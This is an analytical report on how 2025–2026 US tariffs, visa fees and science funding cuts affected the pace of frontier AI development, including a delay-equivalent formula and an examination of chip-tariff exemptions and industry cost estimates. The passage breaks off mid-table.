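# US policies of 2025 that worked against faster frontier AI scaling

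## How government policy can speed up or slow down frontier AI development

Frontier AI development means building the most capable general AI models. A handful of companies do this, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They need enormous amounts of compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply in data centers. All five companies are American, and most of the largest known AI computing sites are in the United States, so federal policy on trade, immigration, science and taxes can change how fast new models arrive, even if policymakers did not have AI in mind.

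In July 2025 the Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan, a set of 103 recommendations for keeping the country ahead in AI. Supporters and critics both tended to assume that the plan would speed up AI development. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes the chip designer Arm, which expected the measures to speed up construction of AI data centers. The consumer group Public Citizen, in *Trump’s AI Action Plan Serves Big Tech, Not the American People*, objected that the government was dismantling consumer, civil rights and environmental protections for the sake of speed.

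In 2025 the Trump administration put tariffs on goods that go into data centers, attached a $100,000 fee to new petitions for the H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, and moved to cut federal money for academic science. Venkatasubramanian, Samaras and Donovan (2025), in *Trump's AI Strategy Is At War With Itself*, argued that the administration's own energy and research policies would deprive its AI Action Plan of the electricity and science it needs. All three had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House's science office, so they were not neutral, but others made similar points. Raj Korpan, in Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, observed that the plan relies on the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of academic computer science, while the administration makes deep cuts to it. A writer at the legal and policy outlet Just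 Security pointed out that the plan leaves out immigration.

Venkatasubramanian and his co-authors describe a contradiction but do not estimate the size of its effect. A tariff might delay the leading developers by a year or by a few hours, and "contradiction" could describe either case.

### Four inputs, and how long each takes to matter

Policy can reach a new model through compute, people, research ideas, and capital together with the confidence of those who supply it.

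Compute has the best-documented time lags. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, by a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives rough estimates of how long a developer waits for more of it:

| What the developer needs | Estimated wait |
|---|---|
| Rented chips | almost none |
| Its own chips, in the tens of thousands | about half a year |
| A new data center | 1–2 years |
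| A very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | about 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

Observed building times fit the middle rows. The sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of power, though some of those dates are projections. Chips that reach a finished building go into use quickly. The cloud company CoreWeave reported about three months between delivery and paid use in May 2025, and only weeks by the end of that year. A tariff on chips can therefore affect a model within months, while a policy that delays power plants or chip factories may not affect any model for several years.

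Policies that reduce the supply of engineers and researchers take effect at different speeds. A visa rule can keep an experienced engineer off a team this year. A rule that discourages students from starting a doctorate removes researchers who would have finished about five years later and then needed time to do notable work.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, provide a rough basis for estimating how much a staff shortage would slow an AI developer. They measure progress by the "time horizon" of the research organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. If compute growth and staff growth both halved, time horizon growth would halve too. If only compute growth halved, they calculate that time horizon growth would fall by about 45%, which leaves about 5% for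 halving staff growth alone. This estimate assumes that researchers are interchangeable, however, so it excludes the effect of a visa refusal that keeps out one unusually inventive person.

Research ideas take even longer to affect AI development, and their effects are much harder to trace. The Technology Policy Institute's *Want AI Leadership?* dates the key breakthrough in deep learning, the technique behind today's models, to 2012, when a network by the Canadian graduate student Alex Krizhevsky won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. ChatGPT followed ten years later. Nobody could have told from the budgets of 2013 what would be lost by cutting that kind of work. AlterNet's *How Trump is killing his own plan to 'make America great again'* reports that Mark Histed, a scientist at the National Institutes of Health, similarly thought the damage from the current cuts might not be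 apparent within two years. This is a plausible guess from one researcher affected by the cuts.

Companies also develop new ideas by running experiments on their own chips, so a chip shortage can leave them with fewer ideas. Whitfill et al. estimate that better algorithms multiply the effect of a given amount of compute by about 3.5 each year. The estimate is very uncertain (the 95% interval runs from roughly 2 to 37), but even the low end makes ideas an important input to AI development.

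Lenders can raise interest rates in a day, but when a data center loses its loan, the effect on computing capacity appears one to three years later. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) gives one example of how lenders' confidence affects rates. Investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to buy computing systems for Anthropic. The largest portion, $24 billion backed by the chip company Broadcom, pays 5.75% interest, while another $4.5 billion without Broadcom's backing pays 8.5%. Part of that gap reflects the order in which lenders get repaid, so it overstates the value of the backing. Still, a policy that made lenders more nervous would affect developers in this way, by raising the interest rates on their debt.

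Sources disagree about whether capital is scarce. Epoch AI counts nearly $50 billion of debt for Anthropic's building program, announced when the company had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue, and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The Information, introducing a panel of executives from three smaller cloud companies, calls capital rather than compute the main bottleneck and cites a possible bill of nearly $7 trillion by 2030. Both views could be right if the best-known developers can borrow easily and smaller firms cannot. Epoch's example is more relevant to frontier development, but it covers only one company in a good year.

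### Slower in the United States, or slower anywhere

A policy can slow AI development in the United States or slow the global frontier, and some policies do one while hardly affecting the other. Development in the United States slows when fewer chips run there, fewer researchers work there, or American companies build less there. The frontier slows when the world's most capable model, wherever it is developed, arrives later than it otherwise would have.

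Suppose a tariff leads a developer to put a data center in Canada instead of Texas. The United States has lost the whole site. If the same chips start up on the same day and the same engineers train the same model on them, the frontier has lost nothing. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, find about 75% of the AI supercomputer performance in their dataset in the United States, and they add that a machine's location need not determine who uses it, since companies rent computing power remotely. (Their dataset covers only 10–20% of the world total, so the share is approximate.)

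An engineer who cannot get a US visa may still work for the same company from its London office, though less conveniently. But when nobody funds a piece of research, the result is unavailable everywhere until someone else finds it. A measure that affects only one American developer may slow that company by months without delaying the frontier.

### The delay equivalent

Percentages of cost are hard to compare with visa numbers or grant budgets, so time is a better common unit. For compute, the conversion to time is simple.

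Take a developer whose compute grows g-fold a year, so that an initial amount C becomes C·g^t after t years. A policy now multiplies the cost of compute by r. The budget is fixed, in the sense that the developer spends the same dollars in each year as it would have spent without the policy, so it gets only C·g^t / r. It is behind by d, the extra time it needs to reach the amount it would otherwise have had:

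C · g^(t+d) / r = C · g^t

This gives g^d = r, and therefore

**d = ln(r) / ln(g)**

with d in years. This is the delay equivalent.

If compute becomes 10% more expensive, r is 1.1 and ln(r) is about 0.095. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that compute in frontier training runs has grown 5× a year since 2020. With g = 5, the delay is 0.059 years, or about 22 days. Pilz and his co-authors find that the performance of the leading computing clusters grew 2.5× a year between 2019 and 2025. With g = 2.5, the delay is 0.104 years, or about 38 days. The choice between these estimates matters more than the uncertainty within each, since Epoch AI's 90% interval of 4× to 6× gives a delay of between 19 and 25 days.

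The two rates differ partly because training runs have become longer. Epoch AI reports that training time has grown by about 1.4× a year, and a longer run uses more compute on the same machines. This growth cannot continue indefinitely, because runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends developers will reach that limit around 2027. Growth in training compute could then slow, and the same 10% would mean a longer delay. The slower rate is also the better guide for policies that affect hardware. For a single company, the right rate may be between the two. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI's total compute grew about 4× a year in 2024 and 2025, which would make the delay 25 days.

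*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a theoretical paper on the pacing of AI development, uses the same trade between time and compute. In its main scenario, compute quadruples every year, so it doubles every six months (ln(2)/ln(4) = 0.5 years). A lab that starts six months late can therefore give half the usual share of its compute to research and still have as much research compute at each stage as a lab that started on time.

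In the model of Whitfill et al., the formula also accounts for the experiments a developer can no longer run, at least over the long term. Algorithmic progress in the model follows the growth of experimental compute, so a one-off loss of compute delays algorithms by as many days as it delays training. The algorithmic delay is shorter at first, because the developer keeps every idea it found before the policy began, and approaches the full figure over some months. If its assumptions hold, the delay equivalent is therefore closer to an upper limit than to an average.

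A 10% surcharge that stays in force for five years leaves the developer 22 days behind in the fifth year, just as in the first. A policy that lowers the growth rate itself is far more serious, because the gap widens every year. Whitfill and his co-authors took OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows after about 2028, and found that models able to do month-long tasks with a 50% success rate would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. They call the scenario mainly illustrative, and their experimental check covers only two model families. The scenario also assumes that compute, not research labor, limits algorithmic progress, which would no longer hold if AI systems came to do most of the research. But the difference between a few weeks and four years is so large that slower growth would still cause the longer delay even if the estimates were well off.

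Of the formula's three doubtful assumptions, the fixed budget is the weakest. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in a year. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. Companies growing this fast can often pay a surcharge and buy the same chips, in which case the policy raises their costs without delaying them. The formula could also underestimate the delay, if the policy frightens investors and the budget shrinks just as prices rise.

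Compute also grows in large steps, as each new site starts operating. If a developer is waiting for one site, a small price rise may not delay it at all, or may delay it by a whole construction season.

The formula also treats money as the only bottleneck. Epoch AI attributes a roughly 30% rise in the hourly price of AI chips in early 2026 to tight supply. When chipmakers already sell everything they can make, a tariff may affect who gets the chips more than how many are made. The five best-equipped developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so they have room to outbid others, and a drop in total compute might not reduce theirs. If a site lacks electricity, r matters little, because a power connection that comes six months late delays the site by six months whatever the chips cost.

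### What to compare with, and what to count

The baseline here is the continuation of the law and policy of late 2024, including changes that existing laws had already scheduled for later years. A policy counts as a speed-up or a slowdown only if it makes frontier AI development faster or slower than it would have been under that baseline. An example of a scheduled change is the tax deduction that companies could take for equipment in the year they bought it, which was shrinking on a schedule that Congress had set in 2017.

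This rule excludes some much-discussed policies. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reports that by late August 2026 the administration had made no major revision to the Biden-era export controls on advanced chips, so any effect the controls have on AI development would have continued without new policy. *Inside Trump's Ambitious AI Action Plan*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, also finds continuity in the plan's support for model evaluation, access to computing resources and AI-enabled science. In those areas, only what the administration added or removed counts. The rule also excludes private investment that was already under way.

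A policy announcement has no direct effect until somebody acts on it, but it can change behaviour if people believe it. A company that expects a tariff, for example, may import early or put off a project. The Action Plan shows why announcements shouldn't be taken at face value. The Wilson Center's audit found that agencies had completed a public administrative output for seven of the plan's 103 recommendations and partly carried out 54. The record did not yet show completed data centers or delivered megawatts attributable to the plan.

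A policy in force counts only from the day it takes effect, and only for those it covers. The 25% semiconductor tariff of January 2026 exempts chips for large US data centers, so applying the full rate to the value of all imported chips would badly overstate the burden on frontier developers.

The effect of a duty is harder to account for when a court annuls it. The Supreme Court struck down the broad country tariffs of 2025 in February 2026, but importers had already paid them for months. In the formula, r returns to 1 when a duty ends, and the developer can move back towards its earlier path. If the government refunds the duty, the importer has in effect lent it the money. The remaining losses are the use of that money in the meantime and any equipment the company did not buy because of the price.

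## Tariffs on AI chips and servers, and the exemption for data centers

The United States makes only a small part of the hardware in its AI data centers. Most of it comes from Taiwan, and Mexico is another large supplier. A tariff on that hardware would be the most direct way for trade policy to slow frontier AI development, and the Trump administration has repeatedly threatened one since early 2025. But as of early December 2026, servers for the largest AI data centers still enter the country nearly duty-free.

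The administration has relied mainly on three laws for its tariffs, and each requires something different:

| Law | What the government must do first | Use since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | Declare an emergency | Country tariffs of 2025; the Supreme Court struck them down in February 2026 |
| Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 | Find that imports of a product threaten national security | 25% on a narrow group of AI chips, in force since 15 January 2026 |
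| Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 | Find that a foreign practice is unreasonable and burdens US commerce, after public comment | 10% or 12.5% on 60 economies, in force since July 2026; higher rates for 14 economies, proposed in November 2026 |

Section 232 gives the president the most discretion over chip tariffs. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* notes that the government need not show economic injury. But the president must wait for a Commerce Department investigation, which may take 270 days, and then has another 90 days to decide.

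### The country tariffs of April 2025

On 2 April 2025, Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on most of the world under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. About a week later, he paused the higher rates for most countries, kept a 10% baseline and raised the total rate on Chinese goods to 145%. On 11 April, US Customs and Border Protection published a list of products exempt from the reciprocal tariffs. The list included computers, semiconductors, memory cards and solid-state drives, according to *Trump carves out massive exemptions from reciprocal tariffs* (Ma, Fortune, 2025). It also included chipmaking machines.

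The country tariffs therefore threatened AI hardware for nine days. The exemption left one large gap, because a separate 20% tariff already in place on Chinese goods also applied to electronics. According to *The Tariff Exemption Behind the AI Boom*, an article from about autumn 2025 in the economics newsletter Apricitas, computer imports from China fell that year while those from other major suppliers rose. The gap mattered little to frontier developers, since their servers came mainly from other countries.

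### Threats of a separate chip tariff

The administration described the exemption as temporary because it planned to tax chips under Section 232. Trump had said in February 2025 that a 25% chip tariff would arrive by April (Buchwald and Eadicicco 2026, *Trump enacts 25% tariff on chips*). The Commerce Department opened its investigation on 1 April, and later that month Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that electronics tariffs would follow in a month or two. In August Trump threatened a 100% rate, with an exception for companies that had committed to building in the United States, and said he would sign the chip tariffs within two weeks. All these deadlines passed without a tariff.

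Tariff threats may have led companies to buy some chips for American data centers earlier than planned. Apricitas reports that shipments of large computers from Taiwan nearly quintupled during 2025, as companies rushed to bring in as many as they could. But demand for AI hardware was growing very fast anyway, and the import figures alone cannot show how much of the rush, if any, was due to the threats.

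Lutnick sent Trump the results of the investigation on 22 December 2025. That month, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) finished a separate Section 301 investigation into older types of Chinese chips. USTR found China's practices unreasonable but put off any new tariffs until 2027, according to the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's *USTR Schedules Additional Section 301 Tariffs On Chinese Semiconductors* (2025). Those chips go into products such as cars and medical devices, so the decision has little effect on AI training.

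### Which chips the January 2026 tariff covers

Trump signed the Section 232 tariff on 14 January 2026. The proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), describes the two-phase plan that the Commerce Secretary recommended. In the first phase, the only one in force, the government negotiates with chip-producing countries and charges a 25% tariff on "a very narrow category of semiconductors". In the second, it would impose broader tariffs at a "significant" rate, with relief for companies that invest in American chip production.

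Whether the 25% tariff applies depends on a product's customs code, performance and intended use. The customs codes are 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30, which cover computer processing units, other computer units, and parts. If a server contains a covered chip, the tariff applies to the value of the server.

The performance test uses two numbers. One is total processing performance (TPP), which the government already used in its export controls:

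**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps (one multiplication followed by one addition) the chip can perform per second. The formula multiplies by 2 because each step counts as two operations. The bit length is the number of bits in each number the chip multiplies. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the importer uses the one that gives the highest score. A chip that performs 500 trillion steps per second on 16-bit numbers scores 2 × 500 × 16 = 16,000.

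The other number is memory bandwidth, the speed at which the chip exchanges data with its memory. A chip is covered only if both numbers fall inside one of these bands:

| Chip that fits the band | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 14,000–17,500 | 4,500–5,000 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800–21,100 | 5,800–6,200 |

The bands have both upper and lower limits. A chip twice as fast as the one in the example scores 32,000 and is not subject to the tariff, whatever its use. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, are above both bands. The tariff therefore does not apply to the newest chips, which frontier developers most want, even without an exemption.

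### The exempt uses and the 100 MW threshold

A chip inside the bands still pays nothing if the importer brings it in for one of seven uses:

- US data centers
- repairs or replacements in the United States
- research and development in the United States
- US startups
- consumer electronics outside data centers
- civil industrial uses outside data centers, such as factory robots
- the US public sector

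The Commerce Secretary may add other uses that he thinks strengthen American technology supply.

For this exemption, a data center is a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts (MW) of new electrical load for AI training, inference (running a trained model), simulation or synthetic data generation. A one-gigawatt site, like those frontier developers now build, is ten times the threshold. A cloud company that installs H200s in a 40 MW building would need a different exemption.

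A claim to the startup or research exemption may well succeed. A startup here means an "emerging growth company", which Mondaq's *Presidential Action On Semiconductors And Critical Minerals Under Section 232* describes as one with less than $1 billion in annual revenue. Research and development is defined even more broadly and includes the systematic application of knowledge to produce useful services or methods. Training a new model would plausibly qualify, but selling computing time to customers probably would not. The American buyer most likely to pay the tariff is therefore an established company that runs older chips at a small site.

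*Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), asks the government to drop the 100 MW limit. CCIA is a trade group whose members would pay a wider tariff. Dropping the limit would help smaller operators, but it would help frontier developers only if they rent capacity from such operators or put chips in smaller buildings of their own.

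### What an importer has to prove

In an example from the customs broker Joffroy's *The Same Chip, 25 Percent or Zero*, the duty on a $100,000 shipment of covered chips is $25,000 or nothing, depending on the use the importer declares and whether it can support the claim.

The filing instructions in CBP's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* give each exempt use its own code, 9903.79.03 for data centers, but do not specify what evidence an importer needs. White & Case draws on other customs rules that depend on use, such as those for farm machinery, which require importers to keep and submit documents showing how the goods are actually used. In *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026), the accounting firm EY advises importers to prepare certificates and records in advance and to separate exempt goods from taxable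 ones in their purchasing and logistics. The proclamation lets the Commerce Department introduce formal certificates later.

A company that fills one large data center with its own servers should be able to document its claim to the exemption easily. A distributor that imports chips before finding a buyer faces more risk, because it must declare their use when they enter the country.

### A charge on chips bound for China

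Because nearly every important American use is exempt, the tariff falls mainly on chips that pass through the United States on their way to China. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the US government would receive 25%. In January the Commerce Department published a matching export rule requiring an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips before they go to China.

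Nvidia and AMD have these chips made abroad, so the chips have to enter the United States for the test, and entry triggers the 25% duty. An importer that re-exports goods can often reclaim the duty it paid, a refund called drawback, but the proclamation rules this out.

White & Case infers from these details that the tariff probably would not apply to chips staying in the country. Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* (2026) is more cautious, because the proclamation never mentions the China sales. It adds that any connection between the two would be a novel use of Section 232. The connection is hard to doubt, given the match between the tariff rate, the performance bands and the testing rule.

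The China sales could also affect American developers by using up factory capacity that would otherwise make chips for them. To prevent this, the export rule allows a license only if the sale does not divert capacity from similar or better chips for US customers. How well this works depends on the officials who assess each application.

### What replaced the IEEPA tariffs

In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the IEEPA tariffs in Learning Resources v. Trump. The ruling changed little for AI servers, most of which had been exempt since April 2025. It also did not affect the new chip tariff, because that tariff is based on Section 232.

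Justice Brett Kavanaugh predicted in his dissent that the ruling might not limit presidents much, since other laws also authorize tariffs. The administration soon used one of them, Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, to impose a temporary global tariff. *USTR's New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs*, by the law firm Hunton, quotes Kavanaugh and describes how the administration then turned to Section 301. On 11 March 2026 USTR opened investigations into 16 economies' "structural excess capacity", meaning factory capacity that government support keeps above what the market would sustain.

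In July, after separate investigations into forced labor, USTR imposed tariffs of 10% or 12.5% on 60 economies. Importers have challenged the tariffs at the Court of International Trade. They argue, among other things, that USTR made no findings about individual countries, according to Crowell & Moring's *USTR Proposes New Section 301 Tariffs On 14 Economies* (2026). The judges heard the case on 30 September and had not ruled by late November.

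### What importers paid, and what they avoided

Apricitas estimates that the US imported about $34 billion a month of tariff-exempt computers and parts in 2025, the largest single exemption from Trump's tariffs. Most of this was large computers of the type common in data centers. Imports of these exceeded $235 billion a year, more than three times the level before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

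Apricitas also estimates that importers avoided about $8.9 billion in duty between April and the time of writing at the 10% baseline rate, or about $19.2 billion at the rates then in force for each country. If both sums refer to the same imports, the second implies an average rate of nearly 22%. Apricitas acknowledges that these are simple multiplications. With a tariff of 22%, companies would have imported fewer computers or bought them for data centers abroad, so the government would have collected less than $19.2 billion.

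*Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) counts $143.2 billion of computer processing units imported in the first half of 2026 on which importers paid little or none of the new chip tariff. A 25% duty on all of them would have been $35.8 billion, which is an upper bound on what the exemptions saved importers. The actual savings were probably much less, because the total includes ordinary servers without AI chips, as well as servers with chips too fast for the tariff's performance bands, on which importers would have owed nothing even without the data-center exemption.

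The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free trade, finds that AI-related goods entered almost entirely free of tariffs while rates on other goods rose sharply. Apricitas notes that kitchen cabinets faced a 50% tariff while data-center computers faced none. AI companies were not the only beneficiaries, since about half of all American imports escaped the new tariffs in 2025, including energy products and most goods from Canada and Mexico that met the terms of the North American trade agreement.

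The delay equivalent of the chip tariff is therefore close to zero for frontier developers. If 2% of a developer's hardware spending qualified for no exemption and was subject to the 25% tariff, its hardware costs would rise by 0.5%. That equals a delay of one day if compute grows 5× a year and two days if it grows 2.5×. A developer that buys mainly the newest chips for very large sites should pay even less.

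These figures end in June 2026, so they do not show how July's forced-labor tariffs affected servers. They also exclude other things a data center needs, such as transformers and steel, which had no comparable exemption.

### Whether the exemption sped anything up

Exempting computers from the new tariffs mostly left AI companies in the same position as in late 2024, before those tariffs existed. Apricitas argues that the exemption accelerated the AI boom, which is very likely true compared with a world in which AI companies paid the same tariffs as carmakers.

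Tariffs raised the cost of equipping an aircraft factory but hardly changed the cost of equipping a data center, which gave investors a new reason to prefer data centers. Apricitas points out that during 2025 investment in buildings fell and investment in industrial equipment grew only modestly, while investment in electronics boomed. That pattern is consistent with tariffs shifting investment toward data centers, but a surge in demand for AI would have produced much the same pattern without them. If the shift made capital cheaper for AI, it would have helped most where capital was scarce, which was probably not at the best-funded developers. The exemption may have helped frontier development slightly by drawing investment to data centers, but nobody has measured the effect.

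Import values can also be a poor measure of how much hardware is arriving. CCIA reports from census data that the number of processing units imported from Mexico fell by 9% between 2019 and 2025, while their average value rose three and a half times. CCIA interprets this as a price increase that tariffs would make worse. However, a current AI server performs far more computation than a typical server from 2019, so the price per machine is a poor measure of the price of compute.

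### Where the chip tariffs stand in December 2026

The proclamation required Lutnick to update Trump by 1 July 2026 on the market for data-center chips, so that the president could decide whether to change the tariff. The Next Web's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* reported in late August that the government had still not published this review. In October, CCIA described the exemption as still under review.

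In late August, POLITICO reported that officials were considering a much wider chip tariff, according to a summary in the Indian newspaper Mint. POLITICO cited eight people familiar with the discussions. The tariff could cover products that contain chips, including laptops, game consoles and data-center servers. The administration might phase it in, and the plan could still change significantly. Technology companies were lobbying for exemptions like those of January.

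On 2 September, Lutnick confirmed that a wider tariff was coming. He promised a "targeted" policy under which companies that produce in the United States would pay nothing and those that do not should expect tariffs, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). This promise does not settle whether data centers would keep their exemption.

On 25 November USTR proposed tariffs on 14 of the 16 economies it had investigated for excess capacity, with headline rates between 15% and 35%. Mint reported that the proposal again exempts servers, chips, storage and most chipmaking equipment. The main exception is China, whose technology goods would face a tariff of up to 10%. Tariffs would also apply to some parts for chip-testing machines.

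The increase on other goods would often be smaller than the headline rates, because USTR would subtract the forced-labor tariffs that importers already pay. The law firm Steptoe calculates that the addition would be 2.5% to 8% for most of the economies (*USTR Releases Its Preliminary Determination In Its Section 301 Structural Excess Capacity*, 2026).

None of these proposals is in force. USTR will take comments until 5 January 2027 and begin a hearing on 25 January. Steptoe thinks the tariffs could take effect soon afterwards. Mint reports that a final decision is due by 11 March, and that tariffs usually begin within 30 days of such a decision. The law firm Sheppard's *Capacity For More Tariffs?* (4 December 2026) stresses that USTR has not announced an effective date.

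USTR has not yet decided on Mexico, one of the largest suppliers of servers. An exemption like the other 13 outside China would leave AI developers unaffected there too, but a tariff on Mexican goods without one would apply to a large part of their hardware.

The wider Section 232 tariff remains the greater threat. Taiwan's cabinet said in late November that Washington had not announced a rate, according to *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款* on the Taiwanese news site udn. Taiwan has negotiated terms in advance, with no duty on chips within a quota and at most 15% on chips beyond it. It is unclear whether assembled servers would get the same treatment, which matters because frontier developers import most of their Taiwanese chips inside servers.

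This uncertainty already affects sites under construction. A data center started in 2026 may not need its servers until 2027 or 2028, and the developer will pay whatever duty applies when they arrive. The developer cannot avoid the risk by importing early, because the chips it wants may not exist yet.

### The case for reshoring, and the industry's reply

The administration wants more chip factories in the United States. According to the proclamation, the country uses about a quarter of the world's semiconductors but fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs. A war or blockade that cut off Asian suppliers could therefore leave the armed forces, the power grid and AI companies short of chips.

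On this view, the threat of a tariff is useful even if importers never pay it, because a chipmaker that expects a high duty has a reason to promise an American factory in exchange for relief. The day after Trump signed the proclamation, the Commerce Department announced an agreement with Taiwan that includes $250 billion of direct investment and at least $250 billion in credit guarantees. In return, Taiwanese companies get better treatment under Section 232, in proportion to the capacity they plan and complete in the United States, according to the law firm Foley Hoag's *Trump Administration Adopts A Dual-Track Approach To Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* (2026). White House spokesman Kush Desai told POLITICO that the administration's policies had secured hundreds of billions of dollars for the sector. Some of those factories might have gone ahead anyway, so the totals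 may overstate what the tariff threat achieved.

The industry mostly shares the goal but objects to the timing. Taiwan makes more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and Epoch AI estimates that a new cutting-edge factory takes four to five years. A server tariff that began in 2027 would therefore raise costs for years before a factory planned today could supply an alternative. One industry official called the idea "kneecapping yourself at the starting line". CCIA adds that a tariff meant to correct excess production makes little sense for AI hardware, which is in short supply.

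The industry has an obvious financial interest, but it is hard to answer its point that higher prices cannot make buyers switch to American chips that do not yet exist. The administration's best response is that its tariff would be meant to influence where chipmakers build, and that relief for those who invest would protect American buyers in the meantime.

In its November report, USTR names chips as a prime example of South Korea's excess capacity and criticises state support for a new manufacturing hub, where Samsung and SK hynix have each pledged 400 trillion won (about $299 billion). Yet the tariffs proposed in response exempt chips. In The Korea Times' *President defends state backing for chip industry against US tariff scheme* (2026), President Lee Jae Myung argues that companies can no longer compete without state support. If American pressure led Korea to build less, AI developers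 would eventually have fewer memory chips to buy, wherever their data centers were.

How much a wider tariff would slow data centers depends heavily on how the government calculates relief. Apricitas expected a tariff that exempted any company investing in the United States, and argued that this would spare nearly all important imports because most large electronics makers already have American projects. The terms for Taiwan are stricter because they tie relief to the amount of US capacity. Under such terms, a chipmaker with one factory in Arizona could still owe duty on most of the chips it sends to American data centers.

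## What wider tariffs on chips and chipmaking equipment would cost

Data centers have been exempt from the chip tariff since it began, so nobody has seen the effect of a 25% duty on AI servers. Estimates of its cost come from economic models, and the best-known ones were produced by organisations that oppose the tariff. These models are still useful because the organisations published enough of the arithmetic for outsiders to redo it.

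### CCIA's estimate

The trade group CCIA published the most quoted estimate in June 2026. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) multiplies the share of data-center spending that goes to IT equipment by the share of that equipment that is imported, and then by the rate of duty:

**78% × 80% × 25% = 15.6%**

The 78% comes from a market research firm and covers servers, networking and storage. The 80% is the midpoint of the World Trade Organization's range of 70–90%. CCIA also assumes that buyers pay nearly all of the duty. On these assumptions, the tariff works like a 15.6% tax on building a data center.

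A 15.6% cost increase would delay a developer with a fixed budget by 33 days if compute grows 5× a year, or by 58 days if it grows 2.5×.

The Next Web thought that the 80% import share was the assumption doing the most work. But the full range of 70–90% gives an effective tax of between 13.7% and 17.6%, and a delay of between 29 and 64 days. The next step in CCIA's model matters more and has less support. CCIA divides builders into three groups and assigns each a share of planned construction that would move abroad, slip past 2030 or be cancelled:

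| Type of builder | Share of planned construction | Share of its plans affected |
|---|---|---|
| Large cloud companies that pay from their own cash flow | 60% | 10% |
| Debt-financed developers and AI-focused operators | 30% | 40% |
| Smaller corporate and shared sites, and sites that could easily move abroad | 10% | 20% |

McKinsey projects $2.7 trillion of US data-center spending from 2025 to 2030, and CCIA removes one sixth of this because 2025 is already over. Applying the weighted average of 20% to the remaining $2.25 trillion gives $450 billion, or $90 billion a year from 2026 to 2030.

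If frontier developers had 20% less compute than planned, they would be 51 to 89 days behind. This assumes that they lose the same share of compute as everyone else, and that they get no benefit from a data center moved to Canada.

The 33–58 days and the 51–89 days are two estimates for the same tariff, so they shouldn't be added together. The lower estimate assumes that builders keep spending the same amount, which now buys 13.5% less. The higher estimate implies that they also cut total spending by about 7.5%, since they build 20% less at prices 15.6% higher.

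CCIA doesn't derive the affected shares from data. For the debt-financed group, it argues that investors typically expect returns of 11–19% and that the tariff would use up roughly their whole safety margin. Its one example is a 600 MW project in Abilene, Texas, part of the Stargate program that builds data centers for OpenAI. CCIA says the project fell through in March 2026 under financing strain, before any wider tariff. One such case shows that financing trouble can stop a large project, but it doesn't support the 40% estimate.

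Google and Meta are in the first, self-funded group, where a 10% loss would delay them by 24 to 42 days. CCIA puts Stargate in the second group, where a 40% loss would mean a delay of 116 to 203 days. If those shares were right, the tariff would mostly change which company leads. The frontier would slip by about a month, because self-funded developers would still be building. The 40% is probably too high for OpenAI and Anthropic, though, since well-known developers have found it easier to borrow than the typical firm in that group.

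In October, CCIA doubled its estimate to $180 billion a year for 2027–2031, mainly because companies now plan to build much more. The effective tax is still 15.6%, so it is equivalent to the same delay as in June.

The way CCIA converts lost construction into lost GDP is also doubtful for projects that move abroad. The GDP loss includes the profits that American firms earn by designing chips made overseas, but Nvidia would earn much the same profit on a chip installed in Canada.

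### ITIF's two models

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, estimates the effect of chip tariffs on the whole economy in *Short-Circuited* (May 2025) and an updated version, *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (June 2026).

Both versions use a demand elasticity of 1.15, so purchases fall by 1.15% when prices rise by 1%. ITIF started with a published estimate of 1.3 for information technology and lowered it because businesses react less to prices than consumers do. In the 2026 version, a 25% tariff raises prices by 22.6%, since chips were already subject to a small average duty. Purchases then fall by 26%, or $12.5 billion, which is 3.2% of a $396 billion stock of IT equipment. ITIF assumes that GDP falls by 0.06% for each 1% of the stock lost, so growth in the first year is 0.19 percentage points lower.

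The two papers nearly agree on the first year, but not on the tenth:

| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip imports per year | $46.3 billion | $48.1 billion |
| Equipment that wears out per year | 32.4% | 22.8% |
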